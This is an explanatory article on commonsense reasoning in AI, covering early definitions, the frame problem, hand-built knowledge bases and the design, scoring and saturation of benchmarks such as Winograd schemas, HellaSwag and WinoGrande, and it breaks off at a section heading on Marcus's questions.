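# Commonsense Reasoning in Language Models and the Prospect of Superhuman General Intelligence

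## What common sense is and why AI researchers made it a test of intelligence

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense means the everyday knowledge that nearly everyone has and rarely states, and the ability to draw ordinary conclusions from it. Researchers have tried to give it to computers since the late 1950s. For most of that time, its absence was a standard explanation for why a program could do one difficult job well but fail at anything slightly outside it. Language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text, reopened the question of whether computers can have common sense, because they answer many everyday questions that earlier programs could not.

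The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus offer a small example of such an inference. In Davis and Marcus (2015), *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, someone sticks a pin in a carrot, pulls the pin out, and remarks that "it had a hole". Grammar allows "it" to be either the pin or the carrot. Readers settle on the carrot at once, without noticing that they have relied on facts like these:

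- A pin is hard, thin and pointed, and a carrot is solid but softer than metal.
- When a hard point goes into a softer solid, the softer thing gives way.
- A carrot keeps its shape afterwards, so the gap stays open. Water would close over it.
- Going in and out of a vegetable does not pierce a pin.
- People tend to mention what has changed, and the hole is new.

### Definitions

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) that researchers were already writing programs for problems that demand high intelligence in people, yet no program could reproduce verbal reasoning so simple that almost anyone can do it. He proposed a program named the advice taker, which a person could improve by telling it facts about its situation, without rewriting its code. He counted a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class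 of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows, but he did not specify how wide that class must be.

The word "deduces" now seems too strict. Davis and Marcus point out that everyday reasoning is almost always plausible reasoning, which reaches conclusions that are sensible given the available information but may still turn out wrong. They describe the commonsense world by its contents (space, physical interactions, people "and so on") rather than giving a one-line definition, and they use examples to show what a machine would have to manage. For example, a robot waiter that picks up a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom should know, without being told, not to pour wine into it.

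In a third definition, Brachman and Levesque's *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) describes common sense as the ability to make effective use of "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to achieve ordinary practical goals. In their view, knowing whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear does not qualify, since a system could win a trivia game of obvious facts and still fail to use the right fact when something goes wrong. They think people spend much of the day in routine and rely on common sense mainly when the routine breaks. They would call a program that only answers questions a "fact calculator", because the person asking has already decided which problem matters, whereas McCarthy's standard would allow that such a program could have common sense.

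These accounts distinguish commonsense knowledge from commonsense reasoning. Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about objects, people and events that nearly everyone is expected to know and rarely states. Commonsense reasoning is drawing inferences about everyday situations from that knowledge. The two are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi (2022) gives the example of a man named Gary who stacks kindling and logs. According to Choi, working out what Gary intends depends on remembering what people usually do with kindling, while inferences that people make often enough become memories themselves. It is similarly uncertain whether a machine that answers correctly has inferred the answer or encountered it before.

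The physical side of common sense covers the carrot example, along with containers, liquids and falling objects. The social side covers what people want, believe, fear and expect of one another. Choi illustrates the social side with a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers see a hostile pursuer and a frightened victim, although the two faces are identical. They withdraw that conclusion if they are told that the monsters are practising a dance.

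### The frame problem

People can easily withdraw a conclusion, but this is awkward to do in formal logic, the main tool of early research on common sense. The best-known difficulty is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It is the problem of telling a machine what an action changes without also listing everything the action does not change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer can add rules that moving an object doesn't change its colour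 and that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions don't affect most properties, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these extra rules. A modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

The programmer instead wants to state one general assumption, that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this because the assumption has endless exceptions, and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. For example, moving an object doesn't normally change its colour, but it does if the object lands in a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, and after much difficulty they more or less solved the technical problem.

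Philosophers had meanwhile found a broader problem underlying this one. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard must update its beliefs. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon resting in it, but the teapot and the room temperature have not changed. If the robot has as many beliefs as a person, it cannot check them all every time it moves, so it should check only the relevant ones. Which beliefs are relevant depends on the task, such as making tea or cleaning the cupboard, and recognising the task requires further judgements of relevance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here. Others reply that people also overlook consequences and rely on rough shortcuts, though this leaves open how anyone chooses the right shortcuts. The dispute assumed machines that store their beliefs as explicit sentences. Language models do not, but some philosophers argue that the problem arises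 for neural networks as well.

### Why common sense stood for intelligence as a whole

If anything might turn out to be relevant, a machine that reliably picks out what matters in everyday life would seem to need most of what people mean by intelligence. Experience with AI programs also suggested that common sense was central. McCarthy's memo *What is common sense?* (1982) reported wide agreement among AI researchers that it was a key problem, and described existing programs as "limited and brittle". He was referring to expert systems, which applied specialists' rules within a narrow field. In 2018, David Gunning of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made much the same diagnosis in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, a plan for new work on the subject. He judged the lack of common sense to be perhaps the most significant barrier between narrow AI applications and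 more general, human-like systems.

Researchers called problems of this kind AI-complete. They modelled the term on "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for a set of problems where a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving all. In his encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Shapiro counts an area as AI-complete if solving its problem amounts to producing a generally intelligent program. Natural language is one of his examples. He argues that understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.

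The idea of AI-completeness was usually less rigorous than its borrowed name suggests. Yampolskiy (2012) tried to make it more rigorous in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. He calls a problem AI-complete if people can solve it and a reasonably fast procedure can convert every other problem that people can solve into it. He argues that the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, meets this definition because any question can come up in conversation. He gives no such argument for commonsense knowledge, which he lists as a likely candidate based on another paper's conjecture. So the claim that common sense requires general intelligence began as an informed guess about difficulty, and nobody in this literature proved it.

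### Hand-built stores of facts

The direct way to give a machine common sense was to write it down. One version of this idea was to state facts in a logical language and combine them with inference rules. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) traces this version back to the earliest days of AI. The largest attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team expected to need ten years to encode 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia and all the background a reader needs to understand them, including obvious facts such as that people who die stay dead.

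The project was still running three decades later. Its 2012 public version held 239,000 concepts and about 2 million facts, though most of the facts merely sorted things into categories. A version for researchers held 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. By 2019, Cyc also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Users reported successes in web search, question answering and intelligence analysis. But Davis and Marcus found it very hard to tell what Cyc had achieved as a commonsense reasoner, because its makers had published no systematic evaluation and few worked examples. The survey *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) concluded that this line of research, including Cyc, had not yet produced a successful commonsense reasoner of substantial breadth.

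ConceptNet drew on the public instead of paid experts. It stores short links between words and phrases, such as "eat HasSubevent swallow". Volunteers supply sensible facts cheaply, but they do not mark which facts always hold and which hold only sometimes, or distinguish between a word's senses. Davis and Marcus found "cook" meaning a person in one link and an activity in another. Both cooks and cakes were listed as useful for satisfying hunger, which they imagined could lead a well-meaning robot to fricassee the cook.

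ATOMIC, a later collection, describes everyday events in ordinary language, including what a person probably wanted, what had to happen beforehand, and what is likely to follow. It had grown to more than 1.3 million entries when Choi wrote about it, but Gary's kindling was not among them, and she still thought the collection was far too small.

Another problem, besides size, was that everyday situations have what statisticians call a long tail, in which a few kinds come up constantly and a vast number of others hardly ever do. No list will include all the rare ones, such as a cockroach in a wine glass. General rules would cover more situations, but someone has to decide how general to make them. A rule that sharp objects make holes in softer ones works for a pin in a carrot, a nail in wood and a spade in soil. It fails for a pin in water, and it is unclear what it should imply about a finger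 pushed through a knitted mitten.

Choi's group instead trained a language model called COMET on ATOMIC's entries. They then gave it a version of the sentence about Gary in which he also drops some matches. COMET predicted that he wanted to start a fire and that he had first needed to get a lighter. The lighter is doubtful because Gary already had matches, but COMET was right about the fire, even though no entry in ATOMIC described the scene. Brachman and Levesque were less impressed. They saw COMET as one more effort to enlarge a stock of knowledge, with no way to decide when to use it.

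### How language models learn and answer

The debate now centres on language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), without using a hand-written store of facts.

During the main phase of training, a computer runs the model over a huge amount of text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that comes next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text reads "I pulled the pin out of the carrot and it left a" and the next word is "hole", a model that gave "hole" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11. The training procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly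 to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody tells the model that pins are hard, but if that fact helps to predict text, training favours parameters that in some way reflect it. Much of the dispute is about how much common sense a model acquires this way.

The model writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. A model with only this training continues documents and is not especially inclined to answer questions, so developers train it further on feedback. They show it examples of good answers. They also ask people which of two answers is better and adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result can replace the human judge.

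Since late 2024, the leading models have also written out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. They predict each token from the text before it, including this reasoning, so they can write down an intermediate conclusion and build on it. They can also list considerations that the question left out, which a model has little room to do if it must answer immediately.

### Terms for measuring and arguing

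Researchers compare models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, the average score from random guessing, which is 50% with two options per question and 25% with four. An accuracy of 60% is 10 percentage points above chance on a two-option test and 35 points above chance on a four-option test.

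The human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same questions. Hurried online workers, careful experts and the majority vote of several people can give quite different baselines, and "above human level" may mean above any one of them.

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer distinguishes between models. For instance, if two models score 96% and 97% on a 1,000-question test, the gap is about as large as chance in the choice of questions would produce. The highest achievable score can be below 100% because some questions have wrong or disputable official answers.

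In 2015 Davis and Marcus complained that commonsense reasoning had essentially no benchmarks. Researchers soon built many, including sets of Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. Models improved on these benchmarks faster than the sponsors expected. Matt Turek, who ran DARPA's four-year Machine Common Sense programme, told Communications of the ACM that some teams had met most of its goals on existing benchmarks after about a year. He attributed this to larger language models and added that it did not mean the models had "learned common sense".

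His remark concerns whether models have common sense at all, which people often confuse with two other questions. One is whether a machine could have better common sense than people. This question is odd because common sense is defined by what nearly everyone can do, and the answer depends on whether "better" means making fewer mistakes, handling a wider range of unfamiliar situations, or showing sounder judgement than the people who wrote the test's answer key.

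The other question is whether being better at it would bring superhuman general intelligence, meaning ability above that of the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of that because it is superior only at chess. Similarly, a system might handle everyday situations more reliably than any person and still be a mediocre scientist. A system that outdoes the best mathematicians might still lack common sense and recommend serving the wine with the cockroach in it.

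## How the standard benchmarks work and how models reached their ceiling

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 Hector Levesque, who later wrote *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* with Ronald Brachman, proposed testing machines with pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

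The machine has to say what "it" refers to. With "large" the answer is the trophy, and with "small" it is the suitcase. Readers get this right because they know that an object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too big or the container is too small. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a pair from Winograd's 1972 thesis, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

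Levesque expected the pairing to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". A program that always picks the subject of the sentence will make the opposite mistake. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any clue in the words the two sentences share leads to the same noun in both, which is wrong in one of them. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program with only such clues should score 50%.

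That leaves shortcuts that use the changing word itself, and Levesque's rules exclude two of them. They rule out the pair "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. They also rule out a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Both sentences in a pair must also sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader never notices the ambiguity.

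Few sentences meet all these conditions. Ernest Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour, and many promising ideas didn't work. He and his colleagues gave up on a pair that said Tom's books were full of mistakes and that some of "them" were foolish (or, in the other version, worthless), because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". Most researchers use a version of the collection with only 273 sentences.

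### How machines beat the Winograd Schema Challenge

Some researchers doubted the test from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would attract engineers who would use "clever tricks" to solve one narrow problem without advancing the understanding of language. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought it was the kind of problem a smart graduate student could solve.

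For several years nobody did. The only competition took place in 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The organisers began with 60 looser pronoun problems collected from books and newspapers, because real schemas were hard to write. Six systems entered, and the best got 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-entered knowledge that covered only the examples already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

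Scores on the 273 schema sentences were just as poor. One program in 2018 turned each sentence into web searches and looked through the results for evidence about each noun. It reached 57.1%. In June of that year Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, dropped the searching and the stores of facts, and used language models alone. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and asked which version the model found more probable:

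- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too big.

They tried two forms of this comparison. Full scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence, while partial scoring uses only the probability of the words after the inserted noun, here "is too big", given everything before them. Full scoring includes the probability of the noun itself, which the model assigns before the deciding word appears, so it favors a noun that is simply more likely at that point. With partial scoring, the accuracy of one of their models rose from 53.8% to 56.4%, and a combination of 14 models reached 63.7%.

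Trinh and Le also measured which words most influenced the models' choices, dividing each word's probability after the correct noun by its probability after the wrong one. In 97 of the 133 questions they checked, the schema's special word ("big", in the trophy sentence) had one of the two highest ratios. So the models were often responding to the right part of the sentence, even though their overall score was closer to guessing than to human performance.

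The breakthrough came from fine-tuning, which means training a language model that has already learned from general text on examples of a particular task. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, fine-tuned BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that learns by filling in missing words, on pronoun problems that undergraduates had written for an earlier project. In May 2019 he and his colleagues reported 72.5% accuracy, which confirmed Hovy's prediction about a graduate student.

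By November the score was 90.1%. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reached it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on about 42,000 new problems of their own. Fine-tuning it on the undergraduates' problems instead gave 83.1%. People had scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another, so the gap was small. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning.

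Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Gary Marcus, accept that machines have beaten the test, but conclude that Hofstadter was right and that solving schemas cannot stand in for commonsense reasoning in general. Sakaguchi's group also had doubts about the 90%, and had built WinoGrande as a harder test.

### Five larger benchmarks

WinoGrande was one of several large benchmarks from 2018 and 2019 whose makers paid online workers to write or check thousands of questions. This scale created a new problem, because workers who invent hundreds of wrong answers fall into habits, such as adding a "not", and a model with enough training examples can learn the habit instead of the subject. Researchers call an accidental pattern that gives away the answer an annotation artifact. Much of the design effort in these benchmarks went into producing wrong options without such patterns.

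CommonsenseQA takes most of its wrong options from ConceptNet, a database of word links built by volunteers. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, showed each worker one concept, such as "river", and three others linked to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions, one for each of the three as the answer. For "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?", the answer is "bridge", and "waterfall" and "valley" are wrong options. The worker then added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one invented. These related options account for most of the difficulty. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random concepts, BERT's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%.

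Social IQA tests reasoning about people's motives, feelings and likely next steps. One item says that Alex has spilled food all over the floor and asks whether Alex will next want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SocialIQA*, took events from ATOMIC, the collection of everyday events and their consequences, and had workers turn them into short stories with questions. Some of the wrong options are other workers' answers to a different question, such as what Alex needed to do *before* the spill. "Get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to that question and matches the style of a correct answer, but it is wrong as a next step.

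Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) wanted the questions in Physical IQA, the benchmark introduced in *PIQA*, to cover unusual uses of ordinary things. Workers writing without a prompt kept thinking of forks and hammers, so the researchers gave them links to instructables.com, a website of do-it-yourself projects. Each worker wrote a goal, a way to achieve it, and a subtly faulty version of that method. For the goal of finding something lost on the carpet, both solutions involve putting a cover over the end of a vacuum cleaner and switching it on. The correct solution uses a hair net, which lets air through and catches the object, while the faulty one uses a solid seal, which blocks the air. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

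HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces, and the right ending is that he "then holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In one wrong ending, he is eating on a ladder. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the passages and their true endings from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and used a language model to write the wrong endings.

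WinoGrande keeps the form of a Winograd schema but has a blank in place of the pronoun. In one item, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ has less time to get ready for school. Workers wrote the sentences in pairs, and each pair had to contain a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which stopped them from returning to the same few topics. They produced 77,000 questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The sentences are rougher than Davis's, and about a third of the questions in the final core set no longer have the other question from their pair.

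| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Chance | Human baseline | Who set the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | Majority vote of five workers on 100 questions |
| Social IQA | 37,588 | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | Three workers on 900 questions |
| HellaSwag | 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% | Majority vote of five workers on 400 questions |
| WinoGrande | 43,972 (12,282 in the core set) | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | Majority vote of three workers |
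| Physical IQA | About 21,000 | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | Majority vote of workers who had passed a qualifying test |

A majority vote cancels out individual slips, so a model that equals one of these human baselines has matched a small group of people and has probably beaten most of its members. The human baseline for CommonsenseQA comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about six points either way. In Physical IQA, some official answers looked wrong to Bisk and colleagues until they checked them on the web. They thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on web text would eventually do better than people on the benchmark.

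### Adversarial filtering

Most of these benchmarks went through some form of adversarial filtering, in which the makers use one model to find questions that are too easy and then remove or change them. HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG, shows why this is needed. When SWAG came out in 2018, the human baseline was 88% and the best model scored below 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. When Zellers and colleagues hid the passages and showed BERT only the endings, it still scored 74.8%. The machine-written endings evidently differed from the human ones in ways that had little to do with the story.

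They built HellaSwag as follows:

1. Take a real passage and its real ending.
2. Have a language model write many false endings, and attach several to each passage. HellaSwag used GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name.
3. Split the passages at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. Train a second model, the discriminator, on the 80% to tell real endings from false ones. HellaSwag used the larger version of BERT.
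5. Run the discriminator on the other 20%. Where it easily recognises a false ending, replace that ending with one that fools it better.
6. Make a new random split and train a fresh discriminator. Continue until its accuracy stops falling.
7. Show the surviving questions to people, and replace any false ending that they find realistic.

The final human check is essential because a false ending can fool the discriminator by being either subtly absurd or perfectly good. People answered only 60% of the video-caption questions correctly before these checks, and 94% after several rounds of replacing endings.

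The length of the endings mattered too. On the WikiHow passages, the discriminator's accuracy started between 70% and 90%. Filtering reduced it to about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three, because the model writing the endings has more chances to make detectable mistakes in a longer text. Those mistakes also help human readers. Zellers's group chose two-sentence endings, which were easy for people but not for BERT.

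WinoGrande has no machine-written options to replace, so Sakaguchi's group devised a simpler procedure, AfLite, that only deletes questions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of these lists, and had each predict the answers to the questions it hadn't been trained on. A question's score is the share of these predictions that were correct. For questions that score 0.75 or more, crude patterns in the numbers are enough to predict the answer. AfLite deletes the 500 highest-scoring of these questions and repeats the process with the rest, stopping when a round finds fewer than 500. Of the 47,000 questions, 12,282 survived as the core set, which supplies all the test questions. The group released the others as extra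 training material.

In one of the deleted pairs, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can work out what "them" refers to without knowing anything about monkeys, just by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey loves. No single word reveals the answer, so a search for suspicious word pairs would miss the pattern.

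Filtering makes a benchmark hard for current models, especially the one that does the filtering. Physical IQA was filtered with BERT, and BERT then scored lower on it than GPT, which it usually beat. The effect is not universal, since BERT was still the best model on HellaSwag, which it had also filtered. But Zellers and colleagues also tried filtering the WikiHow questions with the smaller version of BERT, and the larger version, with three times as many parameters, then got 63%. They expected someone to solve HellaSwag eventually, and recommended that researchers then build another benchmark using the strongest models of the time.

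### Two ways to score an answer

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the tester works out which option a model has chosen. The fine-tuned models of 2019 had an extra output layer that learned to rate each option numerically. For models without that extra training, testers have two main methods. They can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, or let the model write an answer and mark it.

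Option-probability scoring extends what Trinh and Le did with the trophy. The tester gives the model the question, followed by one option, and records the probability of each successive token in that option. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option. In practice testers add logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

score(option) = log p(first token | question) + log p(second token | question, first token) + …

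Log-probabilities are negative, and the option with the score closest to zero wins. Each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1, so long options tend to lose to short ones regardless of content. A common remedy is to divide the score by the option's length.

Here is an example with invented numbers, treating each word as one token. The question begins "To get a fresh wine stain out of a tablecloth, you should".

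| Option | Log-probability of each word | Sum | Words | Sum ÷ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. iron it dry | −2.5, −1.5, −2.0 | −6.0 | 3 | −2.0 |
| B. cover it with salt and rinse it with cold water | −3.0, −0.5, −0.8, −2.2, −0.9, −1.6, −0.4, −1.0, −1.1, −0.5 | −12.0 | 10 | −1.2 |

Under the plain sum, the model chooses A, which it rates about 400 times as probable as B. A is wrong, because ironing would set the stain. Dividing each sum by the option's length changes the choice to B, which is correct, even though the model's probabilities are the same. This correction is only a rule of thumb. If the longer option had been the bad advice, dividing by length would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

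Testers differ in whether they adjust scores for length. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports length-adjusted accuracy for HellaSwag and Physical IQA but plain accuracy for WinoGrande. With partial scoring, WinoGrande has no length difference to correct, because the tester compares the same closing words after each noun. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, adjust for length on all three benchmarks and on Social IQA. Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can therefore differ.

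Another variant avoids the length problem by labelling the options. Instead of presenting each option separately, the tester puts them all in one prompt, marked A, B, C and so on, and compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) scored two open models this way in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*.

In the other main method, the model writes its answer. *GRAD-SUM* (2024) gives an example for HellaSwag in which the prompt presents the passage and four endings, asks the model to reason step by step, and ends with a line for the answer. A grader gives 1 if the answer matches the correct ending closely enough for a reasonable person to accept it, and 0 if not. This method is closer to how people use these systems, and it lets a model reason before answering. It also works when a developer keeps the model's probabilities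 private. But the evaluator has to extract the answer from the text, and a model can lose a point for an unclear reply even if it had picked the right option.

### From release to saturation

All five benchmarks were hard when they came out. For each one, the table gives the best model score in the paper that introduced it, a score from early 2021, and a score from September 2026.

| Benchmark | At release | 2021 | September 2026 | Human baseline |
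|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 55.9% (2018) | 79.3% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Social IQA | 64.5% (2019) | 83.2% | – | 84.4% |
| HellaSwag | 47.3% (2019) | 93.9% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 79.1% (2019) | 91.2% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Physical IQA | 77.1% (2019) | 90.1% | – | 94.9% |

The release scores come from BERT and RoBERTa, which are now only of historical interest. The 2021 scores come from UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter model. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) describes training it on six commonsense datasets together and then, in most cases, on each benchmark separately. The table's 91.2% for WinoGrande is the plain accuracy that Kocijan and colleagues report from the public leaderboard. The paper instead gives 86.6%, which comes from a learning curve that combines results from training sets of different sizes.

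Most of the rise took less than two years, far quicker than the benchmarks' makers had projected, because their projections held the model or the method fixed while the models changed. Zellers's group extrapolated from the accuracy and computing time of existing models on HellaSwag, and estimated that human-level performance would take a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Sakaguchi's group estimated that existing models would need over 118,000 training questions to reach human level on WinoGrande, about three times as many as they had. Talmor's group expected BERT to get only about 75% on CommonsenseQA even with 100,000 examples.

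Developers of general-purpose models then adopted the same benchmarks to advertise what their systems could do without special training. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects their WinoGrande scores. Meta's largest Llama 2 model got 80.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 87.5%, both in 2023. The most recent of these scores is 83.7%, for Google's Gemma 2 27B in 2024. All three are below UNICORN's, but UNICORN had trained on thousands of questions of the same type, while GPT-4 was given only a few examples in its prompt.

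The 2026 scores come from Deußer and colleagues, outside testers who evaluated TypeSafe AI's commercial model Jev without fine-tuning it or giving it examples. Jev writes no text and only returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI designed it for quick, cheap decisions, and the whole evaluation of 346,009 requests cost less than $10, so its scores are better read as a minimum for what AI can do in 2026 than as the best it can do. The scores are also for validation questions, whose answers are public, whereas most of the older scores are for held-back test questions. No one outside the company can rule out that Jev's training data included some of the questions.

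Even so, Jev is within a point of the human baseline on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. On WinoGrande it scores 0.2 points above UNICORN, a difference of two or three questions out of the 1,267 it answered, which is well within the margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Strong models are close to saturating these three benchmarks.

The benchmarks still distinguish between less capable models. On the same WinoGrande questions, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored about 76%, 15.1 points below Jev, when it had to pick a letter immediately with its reasoning switched off. RoBERTa scored higher in 2019 after fine-tuning. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans used four of the five benchmarks to compare 23 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

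## The case that predicting text leads to common sense beyond the human level

Models now score about as well as people on several of the older commonsense benchmarks, and some researchers expect them to go well past that. Their argument starts from how the models learn. In pretraining, the main phase of training, a language model only predicts the next token of text that people wrote, so it seems natural to assume that it can at best become as sensible as those people. Defenders of the argument disagree, for three reasons:

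1. Predicting text well requires modelling what the text describes, including objects, events and people's motives.
2. Models predict better as developers make them larger and train them on more text.
3. Training keeps rewarding better predictions even after a model has passed human skill.

If all three hold without limit, further training should eventually produce a better grasp of everyday situations than people have. Most of the dispute is about how far each one holds.

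### Predicting the murderer's name

The best-known example comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In an interview the day after GPT-4 came out, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that predicting that word more accurately requires more understanding of the story. He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network can compress the statistics of text really well only by representing whatever produced it.

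Another of Sutskever's examples is closer to common sense. Models trained only on text can identify red as more similar to orange than to blue. He thinks text conveys visual information, but only slowly. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, too few to learn it this way, but a model trains on trillions.

In the detective novel example, a model can get better at predicting the culprit's name without solving the case. Suppose there are eight suspects. A model with no information about the culprit gives each suspect a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of 2.08. A model that has learned only the conventions of the genre, such as that the obvious suspect is innocent, might give the right name a probability of 1/4, for a penalty of 1.39. A model that solves the case might reach 0.95 and a penalty of 0.05. Training therefore favours solving the case, but it also rewards the shortcut,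 and a given model may have learned only the shortcut. Sutskever himself said in 2023 that the networks had many of these abilities but were "not quite very reliable".

Critics add that people rarely write down what everyone knows, a tendency called reporting bias. Many of them also doubt that language models form a world model, an internal representation of how situations change.

### Everyday facts from GPT-3

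If text leaves out the obvious, a model trained on text should be bad at stating it. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, asked GPT-3 to write its own version of ATOMIC, the collection of everyday events and their consequences, whose contents they say rarely appear in plain form in ordinary text. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They showed GPT-3 ten sample events at a time and had it write more. This gave 165,000 events, such as "X steals his grandfather's sword".
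2. For each event, a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote ten inferences of each of seven types, including what X needed beforehand, how X feels, and what happens next. (X is punished by his grandfather.) After the removal of duplicates, 6.5 million statements remained.
3. People judged about 10,000 of the statements, and West and colleagues used these judgements to train a second model, the critic, to recognise bad ones. One bad statement was that X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt.
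4. They used the critic to discard the statements it rated lowest, and trained a small model on the rest.

Online workers then rated samples of the statements, three workers to each.

| Collection | Statements | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, heavily filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

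The GPT-3 collection cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for the human one. The GPT-3 collection is good evidence that predicting text teaches a model a great deal that people seldom write down.

This result is weaker evidence that GPT-3 had more common sense than people. Without the critic, GPT-3 did eight points worse than the human writers, and the critic had learned from human judgements. GPT-3's 96.4% is also for filtered statements, while the human writers' 86.8% is for unfiltered ones. A fairer comparison is between two small models of the same design, one trained on heavily filtered GPT-3 statements and the other on human-written ones. When both models completed events from ATOMIC, raters accepted 87.5% of the first model's inferences and 81.5% of the second's. They accepted 73.3% of GPT-3's own. So the machine-written collection was better training data once people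 had helped to filter it. But a test judged by ordinary people can't detect common sense beyond their own.

### Marcus's questions and the next model

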